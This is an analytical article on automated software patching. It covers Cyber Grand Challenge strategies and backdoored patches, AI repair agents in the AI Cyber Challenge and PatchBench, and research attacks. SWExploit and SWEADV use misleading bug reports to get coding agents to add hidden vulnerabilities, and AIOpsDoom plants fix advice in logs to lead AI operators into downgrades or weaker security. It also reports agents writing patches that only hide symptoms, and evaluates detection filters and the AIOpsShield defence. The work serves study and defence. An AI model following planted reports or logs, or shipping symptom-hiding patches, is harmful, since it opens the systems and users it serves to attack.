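For the two strategies without patches, the team assumed that once anyone had successfully attacked a program, the same attack would have hit Mechanical Phish in that round and every later one. This probably makes never patching look worse than it would have been. For the strategy of patching after attacking, the team delayed each patch until after Mechanical Phish's own attack and reused the performance measurements from the final.

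All three alternatives also assume that rivals would have behaved the same way. Rivals may have held back some attacks because their targets had patches, although Team Shellphish doubted this, given how little Mayhem patched. A separate calculation by fuzyll put the score for doing nothing at 258,500, counting a program as exploited only in rounds when an attack on some team succeeded. This method would miss attacks launched only after every rival had patched, because they would have failed everywhere even if they could have worked on an unpatched program.

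The first place in the table is doubtful because its margin over Mayhem is 1,464 points, and the availability readings were not that precise. Even in a program's first round, before anyone could patch it, different teams' average readings varied by up to 1.6 percentage points, enough to move a total by about 4,000 points. Shellphish had the lowest average. The gain of 12,613 points from never patching is much larger than that variation, and Mayhem's actual result also supports it. Mayhem won even though a fault kept it from doing much in the second half of the final, and from round 78 to round 94 it scored exactly what fuzyll's imaginary system would have scored by doing nothing.

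Overestimating the number of attacks was only part of the problem. fuzyll's totals imply that somebody exploited a program in 259 of the 1,422 possible combinations of program and round, or about 13 rounds for each of the 20 exploited programs. A flawless patch on such a program would save 1,300 points and lose 200. Patching would therefore gain points on average if a program's chance of being exploited was above 200/1,300, or 15%, which is the earlier rule for acting with H = 200 and L = 1,100. The actual rate was 24%, so flawless patches would have gained points on average.

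Now suppose that 22% of patches fail, as Mechanical Phish's did, and that each failure loses 600 points over three rounds: one offline to install the patch, one with a broken program, and one offline to withdraw the patch. The average patch then loses about 290 points before any savings. Because only 78% of patches work, the average saving on an exploited program drops to about 1,020 points. The threshold rises to 28%, just above the actual rate. At the 70% rate that Shellphish expected, these patches would still have gained over 400 points on average.

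This rough estimate overstates the benefit of patching, because some patches failed to stop attacks and the 259 cases include Mechanical Phish's own attacks, which it did not need to defend against. Still, "always patch" seems to have failed because two estimates were wrong at once, and better testing before the patches went live could have corrected one of them.

### Patches with a trap inside

Because the organisers published every patch, a team could submit a rival's patch as its own. LegitBS (2016), which ran a contest for human hackers in the same format, gave the example of a team replacing its unfinished patch with a rival's because the rival's is smaller and faster.

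To punish copying, Shellphish added a backdoor, or hidden way in, to every patch it submitted. On a secret signal, the patched program would present a puzzle. Mechanical Phish had a list of the answers, but a rival's attack could not compute one within the ten-second limit. A team that copied the patch might have closed the original weakness but opened another that, in practice, only Shellphish could use. Testing on ordinary traffic would not have revealed the backdoor.

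Price and colleagues learned from interviews that several teams had planted backdoors in their patches, but no rival reused a backdoored patch during the final. Teams may have thought rivals' patches were too dangerous to work with. Shellphish had filled its own patches with code meant to confuse or freeze analysis tools, and did not dare to run its heavier analysis on other teams' patches. Shellphish's code did freeze the organisers' live display while it was showing an attack on one of the team's patches.

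A more successful trap was a fake weakness that one team added to most of its patches. Common analysis tools could find it easily, but it was impossible to reach on the contest's own machines. Several rivals wrote attacks on it, all of them useless. So planted evidence could mislead these systems, although here it led them to waste attacks rather than harm their own programs.

### When a feigned attack would have paid

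Feigning attacks to provoke patches from Mechanical Phish would have been pointless, because it patched nearly everything anyway. A team that waited for signs of a break-in before patching would have been a better target. Both Shellphish and the organisers considered waiting the best approach in principle, provided that the team could recognise a successful attack.

Game theorists have studied the contest, but not this possibility. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models two players who discover weaknesses at random times. In each round, a player who knows of a weakness can attack, patch or wait. Attacking may let the opponent copy the attack, and patching reveals the weakness to anyone who studies the patch. Bao and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. They estimated the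 model's settings from the first 15 rounds of the final, treated the six rivals as one opponent and assumed the rivals would have acted as they did. On those assumptions, Shellphish would have scored 268,543 points and come second if it had followed the model.

In this model, however, a player can patch only after learning of a real vulnerability, so nobody can provoke a needless patch. Bao and colleagues left deception for future work. Their example was a player who pretends to be weak by never attacking, which is almost the opposite of a feigned attack.

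The scoring rules suggest when provoking a rival into patching would have helped a team. A team could launch up to ten attacks a round on each of a rival's programs, with no penalty for failure. Some teams already launched generic attacks when they had no working exploit. One team's system guessed at the secret data and was right once.

If the rival responded with a needless patch, it would lose at least 200 points, as much as from two rounds of real break-ins. It could lose up to 400 if it was breaking into all six of its opponents through the same program. The attacker would gain no points, whereas a real break-in would normally earn it about 33 a round. A feigned attack would therefore help only by lowering the score of a rival who was close in the ranking. Shellphish finished 7,584 points behind second place, which paid an extra $250,000. At 200 points each, it would have had to provoke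 38 needless patches to catch up, which is a lot given that several teams avoided patching the same program twice.

The attacker would also have to choose the right programs, because a provoked patch might help the rival if somebody else was going to break into the program later. With the same 13 rounds as before, a flawless patch harms the rival on average only if the chance of a later break-in is below 15%. The overall rate was 24%, so feigning attacks at random would have helped a rival with good patches. An attacker would do better to pick programs it had searched thoroughly without finding a weakness.

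An attack is also hardest to fake on these programs. Teams could see when their own programs crashed, so a crash would have been a fairly convincing sign of an attack. Mechanical Phish found promising crashes in more than 40 programs but turned only 15 into working attacks. It could have used some of the other crashes to alarm its rivals, but somebody may also learn to exploit a program that crashes.

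A system that patches a program only after successfully attacking it is much harder to provoke, because a rival can't fake that success by sending suspicious traffic. But the system remains exposed to any weakness that only its rivals have found.

The rule for withdrawing patches was probably a better target than the decision to patch. One team wrote attacks that, after scoring, sent the victim's program into an endless loop, which used up processor time and could slow the victim's other programs. Price and colleagues did not measure the effect, and the team may only have wanted to lower its rivals' availability. But a system with Mechanical Phish's rule could have reacted to the slowdown by withdrawing sound patches, as Mechanical Phish did after round 39. A system that withdrew ten patches this way would lose at least 2,000 points in a single round if nobody was breaking into the patched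 programs. All ten programs would also stay unprotected for as long as they were in play, because the rule did not allow patching a program again after withdrawing its patch.

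## AI-written patches and the bug reports that mislead them

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, Mechanical Phish could only add general protections to a program. AI agents can now read a program's source code, look for the cause of a specific bug, write a patch and check it themselves. The usual checks pass many incorrect patches even when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. An attacker who writes the bug report can also lead the agent to add a new vulnerability while it fixes a real bug.

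### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether AI systems could find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help on 53 C and Java projects. According to *SoK*, a 2026 review of the contest, the organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand so that the AI models could not reproduce memorised fixes. Teams did not attack each other's programs, so no attacker provoked any of the patches.

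All seven systems used much the same repair loop. Each starts from a proof of vulnerability, usually an input that crashes the program. An AI agent reads the crash report and the code, looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system builds the patched program and replays the proof of vulnerability to see whether the crash is gone. It then runs the project's own tests to check that everything else still works, though one team skipped this step. If a check fails, the agent usually gets the error message and tries again.

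Kim, Min and colleagues built the patching part of Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning system. In *PATCHISLAND* (2026), they call a patch that passes all these checks "plausible" and warn that it may only suppress a symptom, for example by deleting the function that crashed.

The scoring encouraged teams to hurry. A patch earned up to six points, and its value fell steadily to half by the deadline. Wrong submissions lost a team very little. The organisers multiplied its score on each project by

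1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6%. A company that installed the same patches would probably lose rather more.

### How many plausible patches were wrong

*SoK* also tested two basic agents on the 63 planted vulnerabilities: Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a small agent specialised in security repairs. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and received a working proof of vulnerability. Two people then read the patches that had passed every automatic check and found errors in 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%).

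These figures seem to count vulnerabilities, not patches. Each agent made three attempts at every vulnerability, and the remaining 33 and 31 match the number of vulnerabilities each agent repaired at least once. The error rate for a single patch could therefore be somewhat different.

Some of the wrong patches put a fixed limit on a loop without fixing the reason it never ended. One removed an instruction that freed memory, so the program no longer crashed but slowly leaked memory. Another rewrote the links inside an unpacked archive when it should only have checked them. The projects' tests did not cover the behaviour these patches changed.

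The finalists' own results varied enormously:

| Team | Patches counted | Accurate | Tried patching without a proof of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | No |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% | No |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% | No |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% | No |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% | Yes |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% | Yes |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% | Yes |

That makes 99 accurate patches out of 202. Some of the other 103 were sound but counted as inaccurate under the rules because the team's other patches already covered the same vulnerabilities. Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted most of their rejected patches in bursts on one or two projects, probably because they did not filter out duplicates well enough.

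Kim and colleagues of Team Atlanta report that their system submitted 42 patches, of which the organisers accepted 31 (74%). The higher rate in the table is based on 37 patches, presumably because the organisers left some out of the accuracy calculation, as they did with patches that failed only the functionality tests. On either count, the best-performing system in the contest submitted several patches that passed its own checks but were not good enough.

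Kim and colleagues also noticed during development that some of their faster agents often wrote poor patches that deleted a function or made it return early. If the team had run all the agents at once and accepted the first plausible patch, most of the patches would have come from these agents. The team therefore gave slower, more reliable agents the first turn, but a defender in a hurry will be tempted to accept whichever plausible patch arrives first.

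### A patch that hides the fault

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong patch for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and its virtual machine carries them out. The compiler passes a function's arguments (the values given to it) one by one if there are up to 14, but should pack them into a list if there are 15 or more. The virtual machine counts the arguments to work out whether to expect separate values or a list.

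The compiler miscounted the arguments in certain calls. These calls carry two extra values, so 13 ordinary arguments make 15 in total, and the compiler should pack them into a list. But it only did so from 14 ordinary arguments upwards. With exactly 13, it passed the values one by one, while the virtual machine counted 15 and treated the first value as the address of a list. The virtual machine then read memory it should not have touched and crashed.

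The developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the point of the crash, that the first value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, so the patch passed the replay.

However, the agent protected only one of the several routines in the virtual machine that read arguments, and the same mistake still crashes the others. In the protected routine, if the first argument happens to be a list, it passes the new check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as if it held all the arguments. The program then continues with the wrong values and returns a wrong answer without any error, which is easier to miss than a crash.

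### Which extra checks went with better patches

*SoK* links higher accuracy to three practices. Some teams replayed several proofs of vulnerability for the same fault, which could have exposed the unprotected routines in mruby. Some fuzzed the patched program, running it on many machine-generated inputs to look for crashes. Some had an AI model study failed attempts before writing the next patch. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and had no inaccurate patches, but it submitted only 11, and *SoK* attributes part of the result to which vulnerabilities the team happened to patch.

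The evidence for these practices is weak because the seven teams differed in many other ways. Theori replayed every proof of vulnerability it had, and Fuzzing Brain used an AI model to judge its patches, yet these two teams had the lowest accuracy.

The three teams with the lowest accuracy rates, Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, were also the only ones whose systems sometimes wrote a patch without a proof of vulnerability. *SoK* does not draw this connection, and duplicates explain some of the pattern. But it makes sense that a system that patches on suspicion will make more mistakes, since it has no crash to replay. It would also be easier to provoke, because an attacker would only have to make some code look suspicious.

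### PatchBench

In September 2026, Shen and colleagues released PatchBench, a benchmark that measures how much the usual checks miss. It has 213 repair tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They used it to test 11 agents, including the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge.

Shen and colleagues picked vulnerabilities like the one in mruby, whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report. They also moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the patches from three leading agents had been near copies of the developers' published fixes, so the models may have memorized them. The team also prepared a correct reference patch for each task by hand.

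To pass, an agent's patch has to stop a whole collection of crashing inputs for the same vulnerability, which they produced by fuzzing. It then has to pass three semantic checks, which test whether the program still does what it should:

- **New errors.** On harmless inputs, the patched program must not trigger the tools that detect memory errors and similar faults.
- **Output.** On harmless inputs, its results must match those of the program with the reference patch.
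- **Project tests.** It must pass every test that the program with the reference patch passes.

On average, agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but passed all the checks in only 45.3%. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash in 97.2% of tasks and passed all the checks in 59.2%, so nearly four in ten of its patches that stopped the crash failed another check. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks, so the error rate on everyday repairs is probably lower.

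Most of the semantic failures came from the output check and the project tests. When Shen and colleagues removed only the output check, the share of solved tasks rose by 8.1 percentage points on average, to about 53%. Codex was credited with 18 more solved tasks, but when they read all 18 patches, they found that none had fixed the vulnerability, so the check had correctly rejected them.

Some of the wrong patches were autoimmune failures that broke legitimate functions. One agent stopped a crash in nDPI, a library for analysing network traffic, by deleting the whole section that extracted information about encrypted connections. Other patches rejected valid inputs along with dangerous ones, as an overly broad worm filter does. More often, agents made the repair too narrow. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed later validation, 41 had only added an incomplete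 check near the crash.

A defender could not run the output check in this form during an attack, because it requires a correct patch for comparison. The defender could instead compare the patched program with the old one, but the check would then also flag the intended changes in a good patch. About 7% of the Codex and Atlantis patches that passed the full set of checks still left part of the fault in place. Giving Codex five times the budget raised the share of tasks it solved only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

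No attacker provoked these failures, but they suggest how one might. On the older benchmark, 81% of Codex's patches changed a function named in the crash report, so someone who supplies the proof of vulnerability has a good idea of where the patch will go. An attacker who knows several inputs that trigger the same fault could reveal only one. Codex stopped the original input in 97.2% of PatchBench tasks but stopped all the variants in only 81.7%. In roughly one task in six, the defender would treat the fault as fixed while the attacker could still exploit it. No one seems to have tried this against a working defence.

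### SWExploit

Researchers have tested a more direct approach, in which the attacker gets the agent to write the vulnerability. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWExploit, a system that turns an honest bug report into a misleading one.

Their scenario is a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and anyone can report a bug. An AI agent reads each report and writes a patch. The project accepts the patch automatically if it passes the tests, or a careless reviewer approves it. The attacker can write reports and read the resulting patches but can't change the code, the tests or the agent.

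Chen and colleagues describe the attacker's task as an optimization problem. Let C be the project's code, I′ a possible bug report, and A the agent. The agent's patch is p′ = A(C, I′), and C ⊕ p′ is the code with that patch applied. E(x) stands for what the patched program does with input x. The attacker looks for the report

I* = arg max V(E(x*), y*), over all reports I′,

subject to

E(x) = y for every test (x, y) in T.

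Here x* is a secret input that the attacker will use later, y* is the harmful behaviour it is meant to cause, and V measures how close the program comes to that behaviour. T is the project's set of tests, each with an input x and the correct result y. The attacker wants the report that brings the program closest to y* on x* while the program still passes every test.

SWExploit works towards this in three steps. It starts with a genuine bug report, so that the agent has something real to fix, and analyses the program to find a function that already runs in normal use and could lead to the new code. An AI model then adds invented evidence to the report, including a false error trace and a false requirement, to suggest that the program fails to handle some special case. The agent responds by adding a branch, which is code that runs only when a certain condition is true. Chen and colleagues call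 it a "ghost branch" because normal inputs never reach it. Finally, SWExploit checks the agent's patch and revises the report, up to ten times.

It can't calculate V directly, because the right secret input depends on a patch that does not exist yet. Instead it checks whether the patch contains the dangerous function and whether other code calls that function. In one test, the share of patches with a working connection to the dangerous code dropped from 77% to 1% without the program analysis. Without the repeated revisions it was still 53%, so an attacker would not need much feedback from the agent.

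Chen and colleagues tried SWExploit on 300 bugs with 12 combinations of agent and AI model. Among patches that fixed the bug and passed the tests, between 71% and 91% also contained the weakness. None of the three rival methods exceeded 20%. Reports written for one model often worked on others, so keeping the choice of model secret would offer little protection.

The 91% comes from a weak model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which correctly fixed only 11% of the bugs. The same simple agent with Claude 4.0 Sonnet is a better guide. Given misleading reports, it fixed 48% of the bugs, exactly as many as with honest reports. Of those patches, 78% contained the weakness, so about 37% of the misleading reports succeeded.

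These success rates depend on Bandit, a program that scans Python code for dangerous patterns. Chen and colleagues counted a patch as vulnerable if Bandit flagged it and other code called the flagged function. A project that ran Bandit on every patch would therefore have received a warning about all of the patches counted as successes. Chen and colleagues also tried to trigger the weaknesses with harmless test commands, and succeeded for 10% to 73% of the correct patches, depending on the agent and model. These percentages are minimums because they tried only a limited set of inputs.

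This is a provoked response in a laboratory, though the agents were repairing ordinary bugs, not reacting to an attack. The same kind of agent repairs vulnerabilities. The method also mixes provocation with planted instructions. A false error trace misleads the agent about the facts, as forged logs mislead an AI operator, but a false requirement is close to an instruction. Honest users often put requirements in bug reports, so an agent that ignored them would be of little use.

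### SWEADV

*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether fixed reports would also work without being tuned to the agent under attack. Its benchmark, SWEADV, contains 750 misleading reports, five for each of 150 repair tasks. Each of the five targets a different weakness: running an attacker's commands, loading untrusted data unsafely, writing files to the wrong place, wasting computing power until the service stops, or protecting sensitive data with a weak method.

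Trad and colleagues gave the bug reports to one agent with three AI models: GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R. Between 48.5% and 54.0% of the reports led to a patch that passed the tests and contained the intended weakness. They also ran the patched programs in isolation and triggered the new behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a scanner's warning.

The misleading reports did little to stop the agent from fixing the original bugs. With GPT-5-Mini, the share of patches that passed the tests rose from 55.3% to 63.5%, perhaps because the misleading reports contained more detailed instructions. With every model, about three quarters or more of the passing patches contained the weakness, so passing the tests did not indicate that the agent had resisted the misleading report.

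The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. Trad and colleagues kept only reports that had fooled another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they used the developers' real fix to choose which function to target. A real attacker would have to guess where the fix belonged. The added weaknesses also take their input from environment variables, settings on the machine that runs the program. Someone who can change those settings often has considerable access already. SWEADV is good evidence that agents will write dangerous code on request, but weaker evidence that an outsider could exploit it.

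Trad and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the 206 reports that had fooled all three other models. It produced a vulnerable patch that passed the tests in 85.4% of cases. They suggested that better coding models might be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. This may be true, but the experiment can't show it, because it used only reports on which the other models had all failed. Opus 4.5 did slightly better than they did on those reports.

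It is also unclear whether newer models resist SWExploit. Trad and colleagues reran a version of it on newer models and got success rates of only 18.8% to 26.4%. However, they had to reconstruct the reports for four of the five weaknesses, and they did not tune any of the reports to the new models.

### Can anyone spot the reports or the patches?

A project could use another AI model to screen each report before the repair agent sees it. Chen and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which classified reports correctly 60% to 71% of the time. A harmful-language detector did no better than chance, since the reports contain nothing offensive. Rewording each report before passing it to the agent barely reduced the attack's success.

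Trad and colleagues tested four AI judges more thoroughly. The models averaged 44.5% accuracy when they judged the reports alone and 62.3% when they also had a list of warning signs. The researchers then had the models judge the finished patches alongside warnings from two code scanners, first without the reports and then with them.

| What the AI judge examined | Average accuracy | Estimated share of malicious cases caught |
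|---|---|---|
| Report, with a list of warning signs | 62.3% | 55% |
| Patch and scanner warnings | 55.4% | 45% |
| Report, patch and scanner warnings | 65.9% | 57% |

Trad and colleagues compared the middle result to a coin toss, but accuracy is a poor measure here because malicious cases seem to have outnumbered honest ones by about four or five to one. A judge that flagged everything would have scored around 80%. The estimates in the last column combine accuracy with the other measure the team published, the F1 score, which falls when a judge misses malicious cases or flags honest ones. The two scores are consistent only if the judges missed nearly half of the malicious cases but rarely raised a false alarm.

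Scanners did worse on their own. Bandit flagged only 10% to 13% of the vulnerable patches that had passed the tests, and another scanner, Semgrep, flagged 32% to 40%. Both check code against lists of known dangerous patterns, and many of the added weaknesses didn't match any of them.

The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught about 70% of the vulnerable patches when it had all the evidence. About 52% of the reports produced such a patch, so roughly 16% of reports would still have led to a vulnerable patch that the judge missed. At that rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough estimate, because in practice the attempts would resemble one another and somebody might notice.

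False alarms would matter too, because most real bug reports are honest. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 reports are malicious, and a judge flags 55% of those and 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 55 malicious reports and 198 honest ones. If the project ignored every flagged report, it would leave many real bugs unfixed, and an attacker could try to make honest reports look suspicious. If a person read all 253, the project would lose some of the speed of automation.

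The judges' explanations suggest why they missed so much. An AI model sorted the explanations for a sample of 600 misses, and the researchers checked some of its work by hand. In 359 cases, the judges had accepted the dangerous code as part of an ordinary repair or new feature. In another 161, they had looked for an open statement of bad intent, which a sensible attacker would not provide. Requests for wasteful code were the hardest to recognise in the reports because they can look like requests for more thorough validation.

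### Why passing the tests proves so little

A project's tests cover cases its developers have already thought of: the program's old behaviour and, once someone adds a test for the bug, the behaviour the patch should correct. A malicious bug reporter can ask for code that acts only under a new condition. Because the reporter chooses that condition after the tests exist, they can easily choose one that no test triggers.

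As the earlier testing formula showed, repeating ordinary tests does not reveal a fault that only the attacker can trigger. Random inputs hardly help either. If the secret input is a string of eight lower-case letters, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities, and trying them all at ten tests a second would take about 660 years. A fuzzer that examines the comparisons in the code might find the string much sooner. But it would not find a weakness in SWEADV by varying only the program's ordinary input, because the condition that triggers it depends on the machine's settings. PatchBench's output check is good at catching honest mistakes, but it would probably miss these weaknesses for the same reason.

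Chen and colleagues suggest widening the range of test inputs or restricting the new paths that a patch may add. The second idea looks more promising, because a tool doesn't need to know the attacker's goal to list every new branch that no test has reached. Legitimate patches often contain such branches, for instance to handle rare errors, so somebody would still have to decide which ones belong.

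It also helps to separate the claims in a bug report from its requests. An agent can check a reported crash by replaying it, as Vigilante did with its alerts. If the invented error never appears, the agent has good reason to distrust the report, though honest reports sometimes fail this check because the reporter's computer is set up differently. Replaying can't check a request that the program handle some new case in a particular way. The original bug in these attacks is also real, so confirming it would not justify the rest of the report.

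## Forged logs that lead AI operators to break their own systems

Anyone who can use a company's website may be able to put text into its logs, because the software that writes them often copies in whatever visitors typed. Logs still look safer than bug reports because the company's own software writes them, while bug reports come from outside. Some companies now have AI agents read the logs and repair whatever seems to be wrong, so an outsider can use the logs to suggest a repair that opens the system to attack.

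### How an AI operator repairs a system

Vendors call this use of AI "AIOps", short for AI for IT operations. Most of the recent versions use an agent built on a large language model. Suppose such an agent looks after an online shop. When more than a hundred requests fail within a minute, monitoring software raises an alert, which starts the agent.

The agent then looks through the shop's telemetry, such as logs of failed logins, measurements of processor load, and traces that follow one request through the shop's services. If it needs more information, it can run commands on the machines, for example to list the firewall rules. After several rounds of this, it names a cause and proposes a fix. At some companies an engineer carries out the fix, while at others a second agent does so without asking anyone. Some agents also start work when a user files a complaint, or check the system on a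 fixed schedule.

The fix is a synthesized response because the agent writes it during the incident. Most incidents are ordinary faults rather than attacks, so many of these fixes are not strictly countermeasures. But AI agents that investigate break-ins read much the same telemetry in much the same way.

### From a failed request to a vulnerable database

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2025; final version at USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed how an outsider can exploit such an agent. Their attacker has no special access, cannot edit the logs and does not know which agent or AI model the company uses. They also wrote AIOpsDoom, a program that automates the attack.

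In the main illustration, the attacker wants an online shop to go back to MySQL 5.5, a version of the database program with a publicly known weakness. The attacker first studies the site from outside to learn what software it runs and which pages accept input. The attacker then sends a request that is bound to fail, such as one for a product that does not exist, and replaces the ordinary data the shop expects with a short text. This text recommends the old version of MySQL as the fix for a compatibility problem. The shop logs the text along with the failure because engineers usually want to see what caused an error.

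One failed request does not trigger an alert, so the attacker sends a hundred more for pages that do not exist. The monitoring software then raises an alert about the number of errors. The agent searches the logs for an explanation, finds the attacker's planted text, which offers both an explanation and a fix, and proposes the downgrade. Once an engineer or another agent installs the old version, the attacker breaks in through its known weakness. A single fast run of AIOpsDoom is usually enough to plant the text and set off the alert, since the requests that carry the text also fail.

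The attacker cannot see which requests end up in the telemetry, so AIOpsDoom tries every page and input field it can find. On a test version of a social network, 120 requests left 29 records that contained the planted text.

These records are forged only in a limited sense, because the site did receive each request and each request did fail. Encrypting or signing the logs to prevent later changes would not help, because the false statement is already in the request when it arrives.

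### Suggesting a fix instead of giving an order

The planted text offers the agent the cause and fix it is already looking for, rather than telling it to ignore its owner. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking means that an AI satisfies its stated goal through a shortcut its owner did not want. Here the shortcut is accepting the attacker's ready-made answer, which takes the agent less work than investigating the problem.

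To test how much the false explanation mattered, the researchers replaced it with ten standard ways of ordering an AI to abandon its instructions, each ending with the same kind of harmful fix. They used the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to fool, with the model's external safeguards switched off. None of the orders worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 54% of the runs, ignored it and reached a different diagnosis in 43%, and ran out of steps in the rest.

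Like the misleading bug reports, the attack mixes provocation with planted instructions, because the attacker still needs a sentence that recommends a particular action. It relies more on false statements than on faked evidence that the agent must interpret for itself. An agent that treated such text only as a record of what a visitor had sent would not fall for it.

Even when the agent recognised an attack, its response could cause harm. In one example from Pasquini and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the agent blamed malicious requests and proposed limiting traffic by internet address and tightening the firewall. The researchers consider such measures appropriate, and they often would be. But many people can share one address, for instance on a university network. An attacker on that network could deliberately behave suspiciously and get everyone else there blocked, much as the forged packets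 got Tor relays suspended. The researchers did not test this.

### How often the attack worked

The three test applications came from AIOpsLab, a collection of simulated systems and faults for evaluating AI operators. SocialNet is a social network made of more than twenty cooperating services, AstronomyShop is an online shop, and HotelReservation takes hotel bookings. Pasquini and colleagues tested two agents on each application. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Flash also supervises its own workflow and can draw on past failures. Each agent ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025.

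In each trial, the attacker tried to get the agent to add a software source that the attacker controls, downgrade a program to a vulnerable version, or weaken a security setting. These three fixes and the other test conditions made 36 combinations. Each was tested five times, and the agent proposed the attacker's fix in 162 of the 180 trials (90%).

| What varied | Version | Attacks that succeeded |
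|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Agent | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Application | SocialNet | 97% |
| | AstronomyShop | 92% |
| | HotelReservation | 82% |
| Harmful fix | Downgrade | 93% |
| | Attacker's software source | 88% |
| | Weaker setting | 88% |

HotelReservation was the hardest target because outsiders could insert text only through the web addresses recorded in its traces, and URL encoding garbled that text. AIOpsDoom still worked there about four times out of five. It succeeded more often on AstronomyShop, even though it left only five or six poisoned records per hundred requests, compared with about 22 on HotelReservation, so the text's readability seems to have mattered more than its quantity.

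GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at noticing that the poisoned entries looked malformed and had no reason to contain advice. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that smarter models are safer, but two models from one company are weak evidence for a trend. Trad and colleagues suspected that more capable models make coding agents less safe, because such models follow misleading bug reports more closely. Both could be right, since a better model may more easily spot advice in a log, where advice does not belong, and still follow a false requirement in a bug report, where requirements are normal. Neither study tested the models of late 2026 on forged logs.

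The kind of alert made little difference. In the preprint, an attacker who raised alerts through failed logins succeeded in all ten attempts against Flash and GPT-4.1, the combination that had resisted best. When the same agent checked the system on a schedule, without any alert, it proposed the attacker's fix in 11 of 15 runs.

A success in these trials means only that the agent proposed the fix. The researchers did not go on to break in, and some proposals might not have helped an attacker much. For SocialNet, the planted text recommended a "downgrade" of the web server to nginx 1.25.3. The preprint shows that the server was running OpenResty 1.15.8.1, a variant whose version numbers follow nginx's own, so the change would have installed a newer release. The agents proposed it in all 20 trials. They apparently did not compare the two version numbers, a check that would have exposed the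 false explanation.

The trials also made the attacker's task easier because the applications had no real faults. Every error came from the attacker, so there was no true cause for the agent to find instead of the false one. During a real breakdown, the agent would find other evidence to weigh against the planted text.

Another AI model, o4-mini, judged whether each proposal matched what the attacker wanted. The final version reports the same headline results as the preprint and adds a manual check of 20 of these verdicts, all of which were correct. A very unreliable judge is therefore unlikely, but one that was wrong 10% of the time would still pass such a check about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

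The agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned, and included it in its report. An engineer approving the fix would then see a mistaken explanation supported by accurate facts that an outsider should not know.

### Why general-purpose filters missed the text

Companies can buy or download filters that look for planted instructions before an AI reads them. Pasquini and colleagues tested three filters by having each one check an agent's incoming data line by line. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 caught none of the planted texts. DataSentinel, a research system trained against attackers who adapt, caught 15%.

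None of the filters flagged a harmless line, but two of them flagged nothing, so their lack of false alarms doesn't show that they can tell attacks from harmless lines. DataSentinel also caught some attacks, so its result is more informative.

The preprint offers two explanations. First, these filters look for text meant to replace the AI's task, while the planted text fits the task. Second, PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 were trained mainly on ordinary prose, which looks quite different from log entries. Training a filter on logs might solve the second problem, but the first is harder because a genuine error message may also name a cause and recommend a fix.

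### AIOpsShield

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes everything that outside users can write before the agent reads the telemetry. It does this without trying to recognise which text is malicious.

The defender prepares it before putting the agent to work. The defender runs AIOpsDoom's search on its own system, with a harmless marker word instead of the false explanation, then looks for the marker in all the telemetry. Visitors can insert text wherever the marker appears. An AI model writes a template that picks out this part of the record, and a program tests the template on examples filled with random characters.

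When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the visitor's text with a label. If an attacker has entered a false explanation as a username, the agent sees only that "User#12" failed to log in, along with the time and the error code. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can also tell whether one user or fifty caused the errors. Engineers can still read the original records.

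This works because a program's log messages are mostly fixed phrases with gaps for changing data. The defender can find the gaps in advance by inspecting its own code and searching all its records for the marker, while an outsider has to guess what the system records. The preparation produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded.

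AIOpsShield's protection depends on how complete its templates are. The preprint stated that AIOpsShield "would prevent" any outside user's text from appearing in the telemetry. The final version says it "would potentially prevent" this, recommends that people check the templates, and warns that some applications may produce records with too little structure for a template to capture. The defender would presumably also have to repeat the preparation after an update that adds new log messages. AIOpsShield also does not help if an attacker can tamper with the agent's tools or its other sources of information.

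### What the agent loses

To test whether AIOpsShield impairs performance when there is no attack, the researchers gave Flash with GPT-4.1 twelve tasks from AIOpsLab, three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and in 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

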